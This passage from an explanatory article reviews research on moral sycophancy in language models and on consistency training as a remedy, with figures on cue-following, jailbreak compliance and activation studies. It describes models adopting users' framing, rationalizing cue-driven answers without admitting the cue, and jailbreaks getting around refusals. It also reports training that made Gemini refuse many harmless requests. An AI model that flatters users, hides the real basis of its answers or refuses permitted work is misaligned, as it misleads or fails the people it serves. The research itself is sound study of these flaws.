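| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Chose the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

After training, only the first row improved much, and the last two got slightly worse. Someone who checked only the order of the options would have concluded that the model's moral judgment had improved.

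### Why only one kind of consistency improved

Training seems mainly to have made the model more decisive. It used "must" and "should" far more often, gave fewer reasons beginning with "because", and hedged in 6.2% of its replies to the forum posts, down from 25.5%.

The drop in flips could be explained entirely by the model becoming a little surer of its usual answers. If it gave its usual verdict on each dilemma about 92% of the time, noise alone would make two answers disagree in 14.3% of cases. At about 97%, they would disagree in 6.6%. The real flips were probably a mixture of noise and a lean toward one position. Repeating each question in the same order would have separated the two.

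Greater confidence doesn't make a model consistent when the roles are swapped. It can side firmly with the daughter in one session and just as firmly with her mother in the next. To judge them consistently, it has to consider what the absent person would say, and the training never rewarded that. The researchers suggest that decisiveness may make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs premises, and the easiest ones to use are those in the user's question. They haven't tested this directly, but the four chosen samples fit the idea. They made the model more direct and much more accepting of the user's framing.

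The gain didn't carry over even to another task involving order. When the trained model compared two arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. So although training made the model's advice more consistent, it didn't teach the model to ignore order in general.

All of these results come from one small model, trained once in each setup. The same split appeared in two variants, one that used invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's chain of thought, and both were more sycophantic than the main version. Accepted framing also rose when the larger Gemma model did the grading, from 54.3% to 58.6%, so the increase doesn't depend on the small model's lenient self-grading. The drop on fables was only three points, and each fable had a single approved moral.

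A larger model might behave differently. The larger Gemma left only 10.7% of argument pairs undecided, compared with 33.5% for the small one, mostly because order affected it less, so it would have had less to gain from this kind of training. If many of ELEPHANT's rewritten stories lost important details, as Wang found, some of the double verdicts counted in the sycophancy score were reasonable, and better judgment wouldn't have removed them.

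### Training for the same answer

The DeepMind model became more consistent as a by-product. In consistency training, researchers aim for it directly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines this as training a model to respond similarly to related inputs without giving it labelled answers to copy. If *x* is a question, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are two ways of putting it, *f* is the model's response and *d* measures how far apart two responses are, the training tries to reduce the average of

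*d*(*f*(*x*, *τ*₁), *f*(*x*, *τ*₂)).

This is zero when the two responses agree, whether they are right or wrong.

As a safeguard, most methods choose one version of the question as the standard for the others. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, recorded GPT-3.5's reasoning on a plain question. They then added a cue, such as a user suggesting one of the answers, and trained the model to give its original reasoning anyway. In one example, GPT-3.5 first wrote that oil spills leave plants with fewer nutrients. When a cue favoured the opposite answer, it wrote that oil breaks down and leaves them with more. The chain of thought almost never mentioned the cue, so this is rationalization on a factual question.

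Before training, a user's wrong suggestion raised the share of answers that matched it by 23 percentage points. After training, the increase was 3 points on types of question that the training hadn't included. Chua and colleagues also read 971 chains of thought by hand and found that the share that argued coherently for the answer the cue favoured fell from 27.2% to 15.1%.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried Chua's method on models newer than GPT-3.5 and compared it with a method that trains the model's internal activations to match those for the plain question. With Chua's method, Gemma 3 4B resisted a user's wrong suggestion 74.0% of the time, up from 62.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less, from 86.0% to 89.2%. The activation method did about as well on the Gemma models but made no clear difference to Gemini.

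The effect on jailbreaks was much larger. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in text meant to get around a model's refusal, such as a role-play. On one set of jailbreaks, training on outputs cut Gemini's compliance rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on one set of harmless requests that looked harmful, the share Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%, so some of the new consistency came from refusing more requests of both kinds. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would fix this, but they didn't try it.

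*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a version of consistency training in which the model answers the question with the cue, and a copy given the question without the cue scores each word of the answer, so the model learns from its own mistakes instead of copying finished replies. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies consistency training to other internal parts of a model, and to attacks beyond the sycophancy and jailbreaks covered in earlier experiments.

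Moral sycophancy is harder to train away like this because every account of a quarrel is told by somebody, so there is no plain version. Chua and colleagues had the same difficulty with the order of options, since options have to be listed in some order. A third-person retelling comes closest to a plain version, but in ELEPHANT it hardly reduced the double verdicts. A developer could instead train a model to blame the same person in both tellings. That would remove the double verdicts, but a model that always blamed the wrong person would meet the training goal equally well.

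### Has the bias gone, or only the symptom?

Researchers disagree about whether consistency training removes the influence of a cue or only teaches the model to give matching answers on the kinds of pairs that testers use.

Consistency training can also reduce the influence of cues it didn't include, which is the best evidence that it does more than hide the symptom. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on matched pairs of questions, with and without a user's suggested answer, and then tested it on eight other cues. The average effect of those cues fell from 43% to 27%. Training on the model's own answers to questions without cues reduced it only to 38%, so most of the gain came from the matched pairs.

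Irpan and colleagues recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on a plain question, then substituted them while the model read the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time instead of 49%, which shows that the suggestion's influence passes through those activations. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs made the answers to the two versions more alike, but the activations moved further apart. If the training had removed the influence at its source, we might expect the activations to move closer together.

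This means that matching answers don't show that the model processes the two questions in the same way. It doesn't prove that a hidden bias remains, because the model might register a cue and correct for it, just as a fair judge can notice that the defendant is an old friend and set the friendship aside.

Training can also strengthen a bias the model already has. Suppose a model takes the user's side in 70% of its answers, however the question is worded. If the training rewards only agreement between answers, the easiest way to earn the reward is to take the user's side every time. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, acknowledges work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built to study such flaws. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method could make a model "consistently *unsafe*". They guarded against this by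 training on jailbreaks only where the model had already refused the plain request. That works when someone can recognize a good answer to the plain question, but in many moral cases people disagree about which answer is good.

Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore too much, a criticism that *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) makes in its title. A model that disregards everything a user adds will pass a test made of irrelevant additions, but it will also ignore relevant ones, such as a user's statement that she has already apologized. Chua and colleagues found weak evidence of this in GPT-3.5, whose accuracy on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after training.

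### Testing with unfamiliar pairs

A tester can tell the two possibilities apart by leaving whole kinds of pairs out of training and using them only in the test. New examples of a familiar kind aren't enough, because a model could learn only to discount the phrase "I think the answer is B". When Chua and colleagues did this, the results were uneven, as the table shows. The figures for "Are you sure?" and for the order of the options are the share of answers that changed. The others show how much more often, in percentage points, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer that the cue favoured.

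| | Before | Extra training without cues | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the cue used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Model must explain a wrong answer placed in its mouth | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Prompt includes a faulty argument | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Options change places | 51 | 48 | 49 |

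The training helped a lot with some unfamiliar cues, but it helped no more than extra training without cues when the order of the options changed. It also didn't make answers more consistent when the researchers paraphrased the question. The fourth row is closest to the manager's situation, because the model has to defend a verdict it didn't reach by reasoning. The improvement there was modest.

More variety in training seems to help. When Chua and colleagues trained with 64 wordings of the user's suggestion, the average reduction on unfamiliar cues was 37%, compared with 20% when they used only one. But the DeepMind result is a reason not to assume that one kind of pair can substitute for another, since a developer who had held out only reordered options would have missed the sycophancy.

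The held-out set should also include pairs that deserve different verdicts, such as earlier researchers' stories about cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" and "to shave him." A model that has learned to ignore small changes will judge them alike and fail, and so will one that refuses to judge either. Questions with agreed answers are also useful because they can reveal a loss of accuracy, as the fables did for the DeepMind model when the reordered dilemmas did not.

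None of this helps with a feature that nobody thinks to vary. The obvious remedy is to have people outside the developer's circle write some of the pairs, particularly people whom the model's verdicts might disadvantage. This safeguard has the least evidence behind it, because researchers have compared kinds of cues far more often than they have compared who writes them. Whoever writes the pairs should keep some unpublished, since a developer can train on any kind of pair they know about.
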